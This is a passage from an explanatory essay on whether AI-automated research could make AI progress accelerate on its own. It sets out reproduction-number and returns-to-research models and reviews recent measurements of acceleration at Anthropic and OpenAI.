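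The ceiling could also reduce the initial speed-up, since AI might supply far more researchers on the first day than anyone could coordinate. If the speed-up were twofold instead of eightfold, every duration in the table would be four times as long.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the old ones' knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this could raise the ceiling a great deal when research is automated, but only once. Identical copies also share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and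 the argument is mainly about when it would happen.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, which is how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χa/σ

Here, *a* measures how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment in the next system. The difficulty term, σ, measures how quickly further progress gets harder and is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, but its effects fade if R is below 1.

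If capability is the logarithm of S, χa corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R equals r and the two thresholds are the same. Cunningham and colleagues give a related condition, that Ord's exponent must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent is only 1 − β. AI labour raises it to 1 − β + λ, so the condition is again λ > β.

Separating χ from a shows how an organisation could stop accelerating without running out of ideas. If r would be 1.2 with every improvement in use, but a fifth of the benefit never reaches the next system, the reproduction number is 0.96. Slow human review or a shortage of secure computers for testing could therefore end an acceleration when initial returns are close to 1.

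The model also includes a delay, τ (tau), between an improvement and its effect on later research. However quickly research proceeds, an extra gain can grow at most r-fold in each delay. The same limit applies to the pace of progress while it accelerates, so a tenfold rise in pace takes at least 12.6 delays when r is 1.2 and at least 2.6 when r is 2.4. With Burtsev's illustrative delay of half a year, the minimum is about six years when r is 1.2 and about 16 months when r is 2.4. A one-month delay shortens these minimums to about a year and under three months.

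These limits can be used to check models that leave out delays. Under the linear decline with r starting at 2.4, the pace rose 55-fold in 3.6 months. Even if r stayed at 2.4, a rise that fast would require a delay of less than about 24 days. However, the delay depends on the improvement. A more efficient way to run an existing model can help almost immediately, while a better training method helps only once a new model has been trained with it.

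Burtsev also models a research approach with a finite limit, in which the difficulty term grows in inverse proportion to the remaining distance to that limit. If χa stays constant, R falls linearly to zero, as r does in Forethought's simulation. This agreement is not independent support for a linear decline, because Burtsev assumed the formula for difficulty. A new scientific idea could move the limit outwards and start another period of acceleration after the first had ended.

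In the numerical scenarios, χ rises as AI improves, so R can rise before it falls. Without feedback, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years. It takes 53 years in a scenario where R stays below 1, and about 12 years where R peaks slightly above 1. In the fastest scenario, where R peaks at about 5, it takes less than six months. In the 12-year scenario, R falls below 1 well before human-level AI arrives, so a brief acceleration can shorten steps that happen long after it ends.

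Acceleration can also depend on companies benefiting from each other's advances. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Someone estimating returns from one company's records could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry, and greater secrecy could end that acceleration by keeping companies from using each other's advances.

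### What nobody has measured

Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to produce different kinds of trajectory, not to match data, and says that no direct estimates of them exist. The dates also depend on arbitrary thresholds, with human-level AI set halfway to the limit on the model's capability scale and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. The scenarios therefore show how much feedback could matter, but they are not evidence that a transition would take 12 years or six months.

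The minimum length of a round is just as uncertain. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main phase of training and later reinforcement learning. These reports would show whether rounds are getting shorter, but not how short they can get.

Trammell proposes studying the ceiling by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much each team achieves in a fixed period. Researchers could see when extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point. Keeping the period fixed would help separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. But because NanoGPT is small, the experiment would reveal more about how well agents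 coordinate than about the unavoidable waiting in a training run that lasts months.

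## What progress inside AI companies shows so far

AI already does part of the research at the leading AI companies, and in the autumn of 2026 some of them let outsiders see figures on how quickly their models are improving. Unlike earlier estimates of returns, which come from human research, these figures come from companies where the feedback loop has begun. But the companies are still adding staff and chips, and people still lead most of the work, so a figure can reflect the returns to research (r), part of the initial speed-up, or neither.

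### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

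The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic optimises its models less for benchmarks than its competitors do.

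Software progress has probably sped up more than overall progress. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If software and hardware each supplied half of the old pace, and only software sped up, the pace of software progress must have tripled for the overall pace to double.

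METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Without AI, the overall pace would then be 1.2 times the old one, and software progress would be 1.4 times its old pace instead of 3 times, so AI would have roughly doubled software progress. This doubling is best seen as an early part of the initial speed-up, which Forethought's central guess puts at eightfold by full automation. It is not an estimate of r, although the faster progress uses up some of the easy improvements before full automation.

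The 80% is a judgement, and progress has accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when companies were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Even at the start of 2025, AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress by itself. METR thinks causes other than AI probably also contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

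Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic's supply of chips is growing, so this finding is weak evidence about how research would progress with a fixed supply.

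Anthropic's estimate was similar. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document had a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

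### OpenAI's pretraining record

A much larger number comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The record covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code.

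In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months after the break (0.12) than in the three years before it (0.07). Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

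This does not mean that software progress became seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute or better data, and the record doesn't separate these effects from those of better algorithms. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that loss fell faster because OpenAI fixed a problem that had made it hard to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company could then apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that it had been unable to exploit. On this view, loss fell unusually slowly before the fix and unusually quickly after it. Averaged over the whole record, loss fell by about 0.05 a year, and the recent rate is only about three times that.

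Capability scores are also inconsistent with the sevenfold figure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note from 5 December on why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while two capability indices, ECI and MCI, do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, so a large gain in prediction might produce a smaller gain on benchmarks.

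Capability can also improve with little change in pretraining loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. Loss therefore omits some of the software progress that matters most for research, while including gains from hardware. It does not measure r or the initial speed-up.

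Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow, which is a problem for benchmarks.

### How much of the progress came from software

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He also wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated its training compute.

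This matters for r because outside analysts usually estimate software progress by subtracting the growth in compute from total progress, so they underestimate software progress if they overestimate compute growth. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of 3-fold software progress a year for pretraining alone, and of 3.5-fold and 10-fold for all of training. With the same growth in OpenAI's staff and compute as before, 3-fold progress gives an r of 0.96, while 10-fold gives about 2.0.

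Kaplan's statement doesn't show which is right, because it includes neither a rate of algorithmic progress nor the growth in research effort that produced it. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that returns would fall if the supply of chips stopped growing.

If the first AI able to take over AI research needed only 10^26 operations of training, instead of the 10^28 that Forethought assumed, software would already have made two of the 11 orders of magnitude of improvement in Forethought's middle estimate, leaving nine before the effective limits. If returns then started at 1.2 and declined linearly, progress would accelerate for 1.5 orders of magnitude of improvement instead of 1.8.

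### What AI contributes to the research

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this research that Claude did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each project and how much it mattered, so the result depends on how accurate those ratings are.

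This share measures how much of the work is automated, which doesn't determine how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the necessary work without taking up any human time, people could spend all their time on the other 74%, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if AI mainly did easy tasks, or experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run.

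Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, although some colleagues disagree. If coding took half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work had to grow in proportion to the code, even eliminating coding time could only double output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers can use extra code without doing equally more of everything else. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, eight times as much code doubles research output if coding has a weight of one-third, and multiplies it by 2.8 if the weight is one-half. One commenter on Kwa's argument reported that easier coding made it possible to test more product ideas, but good ones turned up about as often as before.

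Both arguments concern the speed-up from today's AI. The quality of AI's research decisions matters more for r, because researchers who choose better experiments need less compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025.

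If AI's decisions kept improving after full automation, they could offset part of the shortage of chips. But the comparison doesn't show how much compute a better decision saves, or how quickly new improvements get harder to find, which r also depends on.

### One history, several values of r

Even accurate figures for all these quantities might not reveal r. Suppose that, over some period, software doubles twice and the pace of software progress doubles once. Effective research labour, from people and AI together, quadruples, and so does compute for experiments. In the growth law, these quantities are related by:

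doublings of the pace = p × doublings of labour + q × doublings of compute − β × doublings of software

As before, p is the parallel-labour exponent. The compute exponent, q, is the number of times the pace doubles when compute doubles and labour stays fixed. Here the equation becomes 1 = 2p + 2q − 2β. Every row of the table satisfies it, and the last column gives p/β, the returns to research when the stock of chips is fixed.

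| p | q | β | r with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

A company with any of these four sets of exponents would have the same record of progress. If AI then took over all the research and the number of chips stopped growing, progress in the first two cases would never accelerate after the initial jump. If returns declined linearly, progress would accelerate for 29% of the distance to the limits in the third case and 67% in the fourth.

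Errors in measuring labour make r even more uncertain. If effective labour had only doubled, the exponents in the third row would imply a β of 0.15 and an r of about 4.7, because the same acceleration from less labour means that research is getting harder more slowly. Nobody knows whether AI has doubled or quadrupled the effective labour at a leading company.

Dividing software growth by effort growth is a shortcut that requires steady growth, so it doesn't solve the problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models rose 100-fold in six months. If these models averaged 5% of research spending while software and all other inputs kept tripling each year, the shortcut would give an r of about 0.7 instead of 1. But this fall could simply mean that software had not yet benefited from the extra effort, or that companies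 were running AI on low-value work.

### Why faster progress need not sustain itself

An acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress would keep speeding up after human labour and compute stopped growing. Both are growing now. Automation is also spreading to more tasks, which can speed up research even when r is far below 1.

In the simple calculation above, AI that does 26% of the work makes research 1.35 times as fast. Raising its share to 63% would double that pace. Research would keep accelerating as AI's share rose, but the share can't exceed 100%. Once it reached 100%, progress on a fixed stock of chips would keep accelerating only if r were above 1.

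AI may also speed up only some kinds of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of a system until another part limits the whole. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls to 50.5% of what it was, so training becomes about twice as efficient, and further work on the cheaper process can save almost nothing more. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

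AI will probably help most where computers can check results quickly, as in making a trained model cheaper to run. It may help less with new model designs, which are slow and expensive to test. METR's doubling concerns well-specified tasks, so it could reflect a brief speedup limited to work that is easy to check. It could also be the start of a lasting acceleration in algorithmic progress, with slower gains in other areas, because the feedback loop only requires AI to be good at improving AI.

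METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon do so. If it did, the acceleration would depend less on people, but compute could still limit it.

### A test of self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues, in a paper first released in July 2026 and revised in September, propose a test that could be applied before full automation. Progress in software sustains its own acceleration if:

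returns to research effort × effort gained from capability × capability gained from software > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The paper sets the returns to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. It measures capability with ECI. Each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, and the paper assumes that doubling software efficiency adds the same.

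With returns of 1, each doubling of software must also double research effort to offset the greater difficulty of the next improvements. The 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The paper estimates a productivity gain of about 9% per point so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point if spread evenly over the 16 points. The threshold would require a roughly tenfold gain. The true figure is probably lower than 9%, because staff may overestimate their own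 gains and because research also depends on compute.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. The next table shows the test's results for the three published rates, again assuming that research effort triples each year. It also includes a twofold productivity gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers. Values above 1 mean the acceleration would sustain itself.

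| Software progress per year | Effort each ECI point must add | Test result with a twofold gain | Test result with a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 14% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The paper's conclusion that AI is below the threshold therefore holds in every case except the one that combines the fastest software progress with the largest productivity gain. Kaplan's statement makes fast software progress more plausible but doesn't make the fourfold gain more reliable.

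The gain per point can also have risen recently without the average over 16 points showing it. If the first eight points raised researchers' productivity to 1.5 times its original level and the next eight raised it to four times the original level, each of those later points would have added about 13%, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, and Chan and colleagues think that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

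Even after AI crossed the threshold, the acceleration could soon end, because the effort gained from capability would fall if experiments became the bottleneck.

To apply the test properly, researchers need data that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024 to estimate algorithmic progress. Like Chan and colleagues, they want a breakdown of research spending, and they also ask how fast each part has grown. There are no public figures for what companies spend on running AI models as researchers. The hardest term to estimate is how much research effort increases as models become more capable. Companies could measure this by randomly giving some teams a more capable model and comparing their progress with that of other teams, or estimate it more roughly by recording what share of technical advances comes from AI.
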